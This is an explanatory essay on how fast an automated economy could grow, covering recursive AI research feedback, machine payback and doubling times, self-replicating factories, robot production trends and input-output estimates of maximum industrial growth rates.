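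No economy can have infinite output, so something the equation leaves out must limit growth before the five years are over. For its thirtieth doubling, the economy would need to design, build and install half a billion times its original equipment in 14 hours. The equation allows this because it assumes that new machines and ideas become useful the moment someone pays for them.

One such limit is the delay between an improvement and its effect on further research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this delay for AI systems that help develop their successors. His reproduction number is an improvement's gain in research productivity divided by how much harder it makes further progress. If the number is above one, small improvements amplify over successive generations of AI. But if a new generation takes a year to arrive and the number is 1.5, the effect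 of an improvement can grow at a continuous rate of at most ln 1.5, or 0.41 a year, however much research the developers do. The number also falls as discoveries run out, which can end the acceleration.

Accelerating growth can be hard to recognise early on. If each doubling took 20% longer than the last, instead of 20% less time, output would still grow 3.6-fold in the first two years, compared with 4.9-fold in the accelerating economy. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop, because more money and computing can also speed up progress.

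The time needed to reach explosive growth also depends on the starting growth rate. At today's 3.2% a year, the first doubling would take 22 years. If each later doubling took 20% less time than the one before, growth would take 97 years to reach 30% a year. Explosive growth in this century therefore requires either a stronger feedback loop or a large initial jump, such as a manufactured workforce could provide.

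### Conclusions about growth above 30% a year

Davidson concludes that such growth is plausible by 2100, though far from certain, if AI systems can substitute very effectively for people in both production and research. He also argues that growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons we don't fully understand, so 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase. One objection he considers is the prediction of infinite output, but an economy could grow by 30% a year for some time without approaching it.

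According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively puts the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. They put the odds of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Since their estimate also accounts for the chance that the technology never arrives, they are considerably more confident than he is.

Their confidence comes from the range of models that produce explosive growth. Accelerating technology is enough to cause it, but so is a cheap artificial workforce, even without technical progress. They also consider a one-off surge in output from automating many tasks within a few years. Their estimate stays near even odds mainly because strict regulation or shortages of inputs such as land and energy might prevent explosive growth.

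In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh study how fast automation has to proceed to change growth. As Trammell and Korinek explain the result, growth changes if the number of tasks that machines can do grows faster than the stock of machines, even if machines haven't taken over every task. There are then too few machines to fill all the jobs they could do, so people and machines work at the same tasks, and one more machine adds output just as one more worker would. As long as this lasts, the economy can grow by building machines without running short of people. Whether growth exceeds 30% a year then depends on how much the economy saves and how productive its machines are.

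Trammell and Korinek also show that an economy with fully automated production can grow by less than 30% a year if technical progress doesn't speed up. In their model, output grows by 20% a year, doubling in under four years, when natural resources receive 5% of output and technology improves by a steady 1% a year. Faster technical progress would raise growth above 30%.

In other models, more research effort has little effect on progress. If experiments have to follow one another, extra researchers can raise the rate of discovery only up to a limit. Faster invention can also discourage companies from paying for research, because each invention earns money for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Trammell and Korinek add that artificial researchers may need information that only the wider economy can supply, such as what people learn on the job. Learning by doing would then hold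 research back instead of speeding up growth.

### Estimates for AI software

Such a loop could start first in AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the number of computer chips stayed the same. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so e is one, and progress accelerates if r is greater than one.

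In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month and needs two papers to double the efficiency of the software, which lets the same computers run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, up from two months for the first doubling, and progress slows down. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half. If each later doubling also requires 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total.

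The value of r is uncertain. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated it at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Forethought raises its overall estimate to between 1 and 4, because measures of efficiency leave out new abilities and gains made after a model's initial training. It then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year.

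That range includes both acceleration and slowdown. If the first doubling took a month, then with an r of 0.7 each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before, and software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. With an r of 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and the whole series of doublings would finish in less than three months. Training a new model can take months, although developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. Even in the faster case, the economy's output would double more slowly than software would improve, because factories, power stations and robots would still take time to build.

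### How strong the loop is today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strength of the loop while people still do much of the research. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of about one. The paper measures AI capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and a threefold gain in efficiency raises that index by about seven points.

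For progress to sustain its own acceleration, those seven points would have to make AI research about three times as productive, which requires a gain of at least 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports about their work with coding agents that each point now adds about 9%, so seven points nearly double research productivity. This makes r × e in the earlier condition about 0.6. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, although it has been getting stronger.

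The result could easily change with better data. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research effort only tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, below the present 9%. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two members of the Cunningham team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

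The 9% is also based on weak evidence. Technical workers in one survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of roughly four for one of its models. These are people's own estimates, and people can mistake faster coding for faster research. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to an OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026), but spending shows only how much researchers use AI, not how much they gain from it.

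A direct test gave a less impressive result. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, participants have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR had six AI models try to improve a version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on computing. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. That version was already highly optimised, so the test is weak evidence of how much AI helps with newer problems, where easy improvements may remain.

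Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Progress can speed up while easy improvements last and then slow down again, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if that step became free, training would be only twice as efficient.

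Their estimate covers a single loop, in which better algorithms lead to better AI researchers. Improvements can also spread between laboratories. In Burtsev's model, if two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements, the number for both together is 1.1, which is enough to sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

In a further feedback loop, better AI raises economic output, and some of that output pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower. It already operates within individual AI companies, where better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more computing, but there is little sign of it in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's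 productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

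## How long machines take to pay for their own copies

Better software can run on existing chips, but doubling physical output also takes more machines. How fast the stock of machines can grow depends on their payback time, the time they take to produce output worth what they cost to build.

### Self-replication by a whole set of machines

A lathe can cut many of the parts for another lathe, but the castings come from a foundry, the motor from an electrical factory and the steel from a mill that needs ore and power. None of these can copy itself. Together, though, the world's factories, mines and power stations make every kind of machine they use, as long as people run them. An automated economy would likewise need to replicate only as a whole, so no robot would have to build another on its own.

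The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study self-reproducing machines seriously (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). He imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with its instructions stored on a memory tape. The machine picks up parts, checks each against the tape and joins them until it has built a second machine. It then copies the tape into the new machine and switches it on. Because the machine copies the tape as it stands, the tape doesn't need to describe itself. This answers sceptics who had argued that a machine can't contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

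The weak point of this scheme is the free supply of parts. If the parts are advanced enough, copying becomes trivial. For example, a robot could "reproduce" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Engineers therefore ask whether a set of machines has closure, meaning that it can make all its own parts in sufficient amounts and fast enough.

In *Self-replicating systems*, Vontiesenhausen and Darbro proposed a 20-year programme to reach closure. As Freitas and Gilbreath describe the steps, a robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. Next, the robot would also assemble other useful products. It would then receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so the system would also have to make the parts and the machines that make them. Finally, it would start from ore and soil. Freitas and Gilbreath expected the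 last two steps to be by far the hardest.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96% closure was possible for particular products. The rest, known as "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Even a small missing share can limit growth, because a set of machines that makes 96% of its own mass and buys the other 4% can't keep growing faster than its suppliers unless that 4% share falls. The world economy has no outside suppliers, but it depends on workers, which today's machines can't make.

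### From payback time to doubling time

Suppose a set of machines worth K produces output worth K/τ a year, where τ is the payback time. If all the output goes into more of the same machines, and these start work at once, then

dK/dt = K/τ.

The stock of machines grows as exp(t/τ), at a continuous rate of 1/τ, so

doubling time = τ × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 τ.

With a payback time of one year, the stock of machines doubles in 8.3 months. Doubling takes less than the payback time because the earliest copies start making further copies before the year is over. If each machine instead works alone on a single copy, which is useless until it is finished, doubling takes the full payback time.

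With s again the share of output that goes into investment and δ the yearly wear, the growth rate falls to

g = s/τ − δ.

| Payback time | Doubling time with all output reinvested | Doubling time with half reinvested and 10% wear a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 months |
| 5 months | 3.5 months | 8 months |
| 1 year | 8 months | 21 months |
| 2.1 years | 17 months | 5 years |

Wear makes little difference when payback takes weeks but a large one when it takes years. With a payback time of 2.1 years and 10% annual wear, the economy must reinvest 21% of its output just to keep the number of machines constant.

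### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would land with mining robots, a chemical plant, workshops and assembly robots, all under a roof of solar cells. It would use lunar soil and sunlight to make another 100 tons of the same equipment each year.

The team chose both numbers in advance. Four Apollo missions could have carried roughly 100 tons to the Moon, and that mass lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tons for factories that copied only part of themselves and 433 tons for one on an interstellar mission. The replication time of one year was a trial value. The team then estimated how heavy each part of the factory would have to be to produce 100 tons a year. The total came to between 63 and 146 tons, which is consistent with the design. If we treat mass as a measure of cost, the factory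 would pay for itself in between eight months and a year and a half. Most of the uncertainty came from the chemical plant, which could weigh from 15 to 76 tons.

The replication time of one working year equals two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because the solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar nights. Setting up the seed would take another working year before any copying began.

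The same table also shows how much depends on cooperation. If every factory builds its own copy, their number doubles each working year and reaches 512 after ten. If all the factories work on one copy at a time, N factories finish the next copy in 1/N of a year. The total time to reach N factories is then

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N years,

which is about ln N + 0.58 for large N. The number of factories grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year and doubles every 0.69 years, just as in the formula for continuous reinvestment. After ten working years there are 12,367 factories, 24 times as many as without cooperation.

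Freitas and Gilbreath describe the design as a proof of principle with only crude numbers. They add that factories on a flat surface eventually surround one another, so those in the middle have no room to build copies next to them. Growth then slows from exponential to quadratic, unless transport can bring materials in and carry new equipment out.

Self-replication appealed to space planners because it could turn a small payload into a large industry. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes an example in which a 100-ton payload on the Moon has to produce a million tons of solar cells. Without replication, this would take 6,000 years. If the payload could double its equipment every year, it could grow for 12 years, then switch to making solar cells and finish in under 14 years total.

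### Factories that produce their own weight

Hanson (2016) gives a much shorter estimate in *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of brain emulations that doubles every few weeks. He bases this partly on how long today's factories take to duplicate their own mass and partly on the historical trend in growth rates. He attributes the fast growth mainly to the workforce being manufactured, with faster minds contributing little.

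But mass is a poor guide to payback when a factory buys its materials. A plant that weighs 10,000 tons and cost $200 million might ship 10,000 tons of metal parts a month, so it would produce its own weight every month. If the parts sell for $50 million and the plant spends $40 million on steel and other supplies, it adds only $10 million of value a month and needs 20 months to pay for itself. The steelworks and mines that supply it would have to double as well. NASA's factory takes longer to duplicate its mass partly because it starts from raw soil and has to do the work of the mines and steelworks itself.

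A critic on the economics website Econlib (2016) objected that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. The objection seems right about factories. We can't infer from their output by weight how soon a whole economy could copy itself, so the estimate of a few weeks depends heavily on the historical trend.

Hanson identifies one way a fast-growing economy could shorten its payback time, which is to build less durable equipment. In an economy that doubles every month, a machine that lasts ten years is worth little more than one that lasts a year, because after a year the economy is thousands of times as large. Cheaper, short-lived machines would then be the better investment.

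### An estimate from American factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, the authors of Forethought's 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate the initial doubling time of an automated economy in two ways. Their first estimate uses American manufacturing as a whole, which has about $5.4 trillion of capital and adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year. (The essay prints both amounts in billions, which is a thousand times too small.) Value added is what manufacturers earn from sales minus what they pay for materials and services. The payback time is

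5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years,

and with all output reinvested, the capital doubles in 2.1 × 0.69 = 1.4 years. The essay states the payback formula upside down, but the result of 2.1 years comes from dividing capital by value added.

This calculation assumes that all value added can be spent on new machines, although much of it now goes to wages. That makes sense if machines do the work without wages, but the estimate then leaves out the cost of building those machines. It also leaves out wear, which would raise the doubling time from 17 months to 21 if 8% of the capital wore out each year.

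Including suppliers could lengthen the payback time further. Manufacturers that double their output also need twice as much ore, electricity and transport, and the industries that provide these have capital of their own. An estimate can include these industries by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. On the other hand, many factories stand idle for part of the day. Robots could run them around the clock, so the same buildings and machines would produce more and pay for themselves sooner.

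### An estimate from the price of a robot

Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, or about $27 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years to account for building the robot factories and the added expense of building quickly. They then shorten it to about a year for an economy with today's physical technology and plenty of AI labour to plan and organise the work.

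These adjustments are much larger than the difference between the two methods, so the agreement on roughly a year is weaker support than it looks. The essay also gives its result as about one year in one place and a few years in another. It is easier to defend Davidson and Hadshar's broader conclusion that the first doublings would take on the order of a year, rather than a month or a decade.

The 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a robot would pay for itself in six weeks, much sooner than Davidson and Hadshar's five months. It assumes that the robot costs $30,000 to produce and does work worth $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, or about $260,000 a year. Nearly all of the difference between the two estimates comes from the price of the robot.

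Present prices are higher, in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars according to the series, because companies still build humanoids in small numbers with much custom engineering. Tesla aims to sell its Optimus robot for less than $20,000 once it produces it at scale. Doing work worth $30 an hour, a $200,000 robot would pay for itself in nine months and a $20,000 robot in four weeks. Both payback times assume the robot can do a person's job around the clock, which current models can't.

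The computers that do the thinking could also pay for themselves quickly, although this is much less certain. The series assumes that a server, including its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and can replace over a hundred workers. It gives a payback time of about a week, but the same figures give almost three weeks if each worker's labour is valued at $30 an hour. The estimate of how much computing a human brain's work requires could be a hundred times too high or too low. If it is a hundred times too low, the server would take more than five years to pay for itself.

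### Why an economy doubles more slowly than a robot pays for itself

A robot produces little without a workplace, so the payback time used in the formula should include the buildings and other equipment it needs. Counting only the robot would suggest that if it pays for itself in six weeks, the economy could double in four. A plant with $400,000 of buildings and equipment and $200,000 of value added per job, which is close to the ratio in American manufacturing, would take two years to pay for itself even if its robots were free. With one $30,000 robot per job it would take 2.15 years, and with one $100,000 robot it would take 2.5 years. Cheaper robots can therefore shorten the plant's payback time by only a few months.

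The model in *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a similar result. With factories running close to their practical maximum, replacing $30,000 robots and their computers with free labour raises the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85 a year. The paper's third part allows for further changes in how factories operate, and its central estimate of the whole economy's shortest doubling time is four to eight months. Even this is several times longer than the four weeks that a single robot's payback would imply.

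The value of a robot's work would also fall from today's $30 an hour as robots became common, because competition would push it down to what a robot must earn to be worth building, as in Hanson's 2001 model. If the economy doubled every year, other capital would earn about 69% of its cost annually. Adding 20% a year for wear, a $30,000 robot would have to earn about $27,000 a year, or $3 an hour plus electricity. At that wage, its payback time would be 13 months. The six-week payback time therefore measures how profitable the first robots would be, and that profit would give investors a strong reason to build them fast.

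### How many robots there are now

In Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report, robot production in 2025 and its recent growth look like this:

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
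| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The world's stock of robots has grown much more slowly than the production of humanoids. By Davidson and Hadshar's figures, its most recent doubling took six years, or about 12% growth a year.

If humanoid production had always doubled every six months, companies would have built about 21,000 humanoids by the end of 2025. Reaching a billion would take between 15 and 16 more doublings. At one doubling a year, companies would build the billionth in about 2041.

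The present pace of humanoid robot production is weak evidence of how fast robots could replicate themselves. Most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since few of them can do useful work. Investors fund the factories with money earned elsewhere, and the parts come from an industrial economy thousands of times larger. Under these conditions, a small sector can double every six months even if its products would never earn enough to buy a single copy of themselves. Denain and Rivière consider the trend in four-legged robots more reliable, because customers use those for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers have also brought the price of four-legged robots down to as little as $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

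Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand to estimate how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became useful. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it, doubling every eight months. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was 1.4 to 2.2 times as high during the surge as before it. With a similar surge, production of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots could double every 10 to 16 months. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, while robot makers would have to outbid other buyers for factories and parts.

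Building new factories would cause the first delay. A factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost doesn't matter and two years or more in most Western countries, although American companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so a shortage of workers seems unlikely to prevent the expansion.

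Precision gears are harder to obtain. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If robot makers bought the whole current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times as many as in 2025. Hands with many joints would need more gears, and Tesla's current design has around 50 actuators in each hand. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could multiply reducer production by 10 to 30 by 2030.

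If the surge began at the end of 2027, they consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. They assume that people still run the factories, without help from the new robots. If each robot did $240,000 of work a year, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate, then building 10 million a year would add $2.4 trillion of annual work with each year's production, almost as much as the value American manufacturing adds now. Robots could then begin to noticeably affect how fast the economy builds more of them, though the price of their work would probably fall well before that point.

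## The fastest growth that today's production methods allow

Counting the capital of a robot factory's suppliers, and of their suppliers in turn, requires data on the whole economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses government statistics to estimate how fast American industry could copy itself if robots and AI systems did all the work but every factory kept its present methods. For plants that run day and night, he finds a growth rate of 0.79 a year, or a doubling in under 11 months. Allowing for depletion, construction delays and consumption raises the doubling time to about two years.

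### Input-output tables

Each column of an input-output table lists what one industry bought from the others in a year. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists electricity, ore and machining. Dividing each amount by the value of the aluminium produced that year gives the inputs per dollar of output.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, according to AI Frontiers, came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could prepare for another war.

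A growth calculation also requires data on the machines and buildings each industry must own per dollar of yearly output, and on how fast they wear out. A car plant uses up steel as it makes cars, but its presses last for years. A growing car industry therefore buys steel in proportion to its output, and presses in proportion to the increase in its output, plus replacements for those that wear out.

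### The von Neumann growth rate

Suppose an economy has only two industries, steel and machinery. Producing $1 of steel a year uses up $0.20 of steel and requires $1.50 worth of machines. Producing $1 of machinery a year uses up $0.40 of steel and requires $1 worth of machines. A tenth of all machines wears out every year, and nobody consumes anything.

Let x₁ be the yearly output of steel and x₂ that of machinery. If all the steel finds a use, then

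x₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂, which gives x₁ = 0.5x₂.

The machinery output has to replace worn machines and increase the stock at the growth rate g:

x₂ = (g + 0.1) × (1.5x₁ + x₂) = (g + 0.1) × 1.75x₂.

A dollar of yearly machinery output requires $1 of machines in the machine works and another $0.75 in the steel mill that supplies it, so the payback time is 1.75 years. Using this payback time as in the earlier formula gives g = 1/1.75 − 0.1 = 0.47 a year, and the economy doubles in about 18 months.

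This speed depends on the right mix of industries. If the economy makes $50 of steel and $100 of machinery a year, it has $175 of machines. It replaces $17.50 of them and adds $82.50, so its stock of machines grows by 47% a year. If it made $100 of each product instead, $40 of the steel would go unused. It would have $250 of machines, replace $25 of them and add $75, so the stock would grow by 30%.

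John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate for any number of industries, and economists call it the von Neumann growth rate. Let the matrix A hold the inputs each industry uses up per dollar of output, B the capital it needs and D the yearly wear on that capital. If x is the list of outputs, then

(I − A − D)x = gBx,

where I is the identity matrix. The left side is what remains after industries have used up their inputs and replaced worn equipment, and the right side is the new capital that growth requires. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem, because the equation holds only for particular values of g, each with its own mix x. The largest g is the fastest possible growth rate, and its mix contains a positive amount of every product.

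### Data from 398 American industries

Binder uses the American tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, which distinguish 398 industries. In his data, private businesses own about $27 trillion of equipment and structures. He adds roads, water systems and public power utilities, which he assigns to the industries that use them, bringing the total to about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2 to 4%.

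The capital data are much coarser than the purchasing data. They cover only about 70 broad industries, so each detailed industry is assigned the average capital needs of its group.

Binder adds two industries, robots and computing. There are no statistics on a mature robot industry, so Binder estimates its inputs by combining those of existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. Binder models robot factories on car plants. Each robot body costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. Data centres own the computers and sell computing to all other industries, including those that use robots.

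The results also depend on how many hours plants run. The Census Bureau asks American manufacturers how much they could produce with full use of their existing shifts, and how much in a national emergency with no limits on working hours. The emergency figure still allows for maintenance and other stoppages. Binder adds a theoretical maximum, with every plant running all 168 hours of the week.

The table gives the annual growth rates from his 9 May 2026 revision. Each row also includes the costs from the rows above it.

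| Included in the calculation | Present use of plants | Full use of existing shifts | Emergency use | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier ores and fuels | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

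With delays but no consumption, output doubles in 1.2 years at emergency use and in nine months at 168 hours a week. Consumption lengthens these doubling times to 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively.

The low cost of robots and computing in the second row depends on Binder's price estimates. AI Frontiers states that even a tenfold increase in this cost would make no significant difference. But in the series itself, such an increase lowers growth at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18.

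Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Robots could change tools faster than people do, but hot equipment would still have to cool. The 168-hour column is probably too high, because it assumes mines now run only 46 hours a week. That figure comes from employment statistics and seems to be the length of a miner's working week, but many mines work in shifts and oil wells pump day and night. Heavier use may also wear machines out sooner. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency use and nine points lower at 168 hours.

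### Ores and fuels

A growing economy has to mine poorer ores and drill deeper wells, which takes more equipment for each tonne or barrel. Binder represents this by increasing the capital that mining industries need per unit of output.

Copper is the most important case among the common metals. The average ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today, and each halving of the grade roughly doubles the rock a mine must process per tonne of metal. In an economy five times as large as today's, new mines would work ore with about 0.25% copper and need twice as much capital per tonne as they do now. In an economy ten times as large, the grade would be about 0.15% and new mines would need 3.3 times as much. Below about 0.1%, most copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

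Long before that point, manufacturers could replace copper with aluminium in many uses. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper cable that carries the same current, but it weighs half as much. Iron, which a fast-growing economy needs in far larger amounts, would require at most 1.4 times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times as large. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Some rarer metals, including dysprosium for magnets and iridium for making hydrogen, would become much more expensive, but other materials could replace them with some loss of performance.

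Oil is a more serious constraint. By 2024 the world had extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far went into building the present capital stock. Doubling that stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel that vehicles and factories burn in the meantime. Growing the economy fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times as large, and coal much longer, but burning them on this scale would severely damage the climate.

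Replacing fossil fuels with electricity would slow growth considerably. At emergency use and with costs projected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 a year with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage doesn't last through a night, so a solar grid would need more storage or other sources of power.

The growth figure in the third row of the results table is therefore optimistic. Binder doubles the capital needs of mining and drilling, which lowers growth to 0.70, and assumes the doubling also covers the switch to renewable power. But his own calculations for a fully electric economy give 0.45 to 0.50, before accounting for construction delays.

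### Why delays cost more in a fast economy

A factory under construction ties up steel and machinery that produce nothing yet. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up a dollar for two years costs about 10 cents. In an economy that grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, the same dollar could have grown to about $5 in that time.

A model with one kind of capital shows how this limits growth. Suppose capital would grow at a rate k without delays, but every new machine takes L years to start work. The machines that start work today come from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

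g = k × exp(−gL).

With a delay of six months, this gives the following results.

| Growth rate without delay | Growth rate with delay | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 10 months | 14 months |
| 2 | 1.13 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 1.71 | 2 months | 5 months |

The delay lowers the growth rate by about a quarter in the first row and by more than half in the last. Once an economy grows this fast, each doubling of its machines' productivity helps less than the one before, and shorter construction times matter more.

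Binder applies the same idea to all 398 industries, with separate delays for structures and equipment. In his central case, the average delay is six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because builders use materials gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a year of building. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

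Even much longer delays would leave growth fast by present standards. If the delay averaged two years for structures and about five weeks for equipment, the growth rate at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.48 per year, which means doubling in 17 months. That figure doesn't include depletion.

By the simple formula above, Binder's central delays would lower growth in the fully electric economy from 0.45–0.50 a year to roughly 0.40–0.44. Output would then double in 19 to 21 months if the economy's owners reinvested everything. This is a better estimate than 1.2 years for an economy that has largely given up fossil fuels.

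### How much people would consume

Any output that people consume can't build more machines. To estimate how much they would save, Binder uses the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics for dividing output between present and future consumption. Let G be the growth rate when all output is reinvested, ρ the rate at which people discount the future, and η the speed at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Growth is then

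g = (G − ρ) / η.

An extra dollar is worth half as much to a person who consumes twice as much if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. A higher η therefore gives people who expect to be rich soon less reason to save now. A high risk of war or another catastrophe raises ρ, because people may not live to enjoy their savings.

The last row of Binder's table corresponds to an η of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 0.1 a year. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2, and the most common answer in a survey of more than 200 economists was 1. If we keep his rate of 0.59 but discount the future by only 2% a year, the doubling time is 15 months with an η of 1 and 29 months with an η of 2.

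Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder argues that this tells us little about an automated economy, because extra factories today would have no workers to run them. He also expects competition to keep saving high. If two countries of equal size could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half, the other is more than twice as large after two years and seven times as large after five. He argues in an interview with Moorhouse (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, 2026) that this gap makes restraint in reinvesting unstable.

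The argument is strongest when rivals fear each other or value their relative size. In that case, even one large owner who reinvests nearly everything would eventually set the growth rate of the whole economy. The argument is much weaker if one government or company controls most of the machines, or if the owners agree on limits, because owners could then consume more without falling behind.

Moderate saving would still allow fast growth. AI Frontiers gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which matches Binder's growth rates before accounting for depletion and delays. With both included, the same economy would take a little over two years to double, and people's consumption would double too.

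### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The von Neumann rate applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries, and the American economy is far from that mix.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Basic metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
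| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Together these industries make up about a tenth of American output now and more than three-fifths in the fastest-growing mix. Robots account for only 1.4% of that mix and data centres for 0.5%.

Binder first estimates the length of the transition with a simple model. Investors divert a fraction f of the existing economy's output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate G. If capital is worth v years of output, the automated sector matches the old economy after

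ln(1 + Gv/f) / G years.

About 13% of American output now goes into physical capital. Total output would double in about five years if all of that investment went to the automated sector, and in about twelve if only 0.1% of output did. A contribution 130 times smaller delays doubling by only seven years because the automated sector builds most of its own capital.

His detailed model covers 71 industries and looks for the fastest path to the new mix while keeping consumption at or above its present level. He uses energy production to measure the economy's size because every industry needs energy and energy is the slowest of the important industries to expand. Machinery and metal output double within months. Energy production takes 2.4 years to double if plants run at emergency levels and new capital starts work at once, and about four years with realistic delays.

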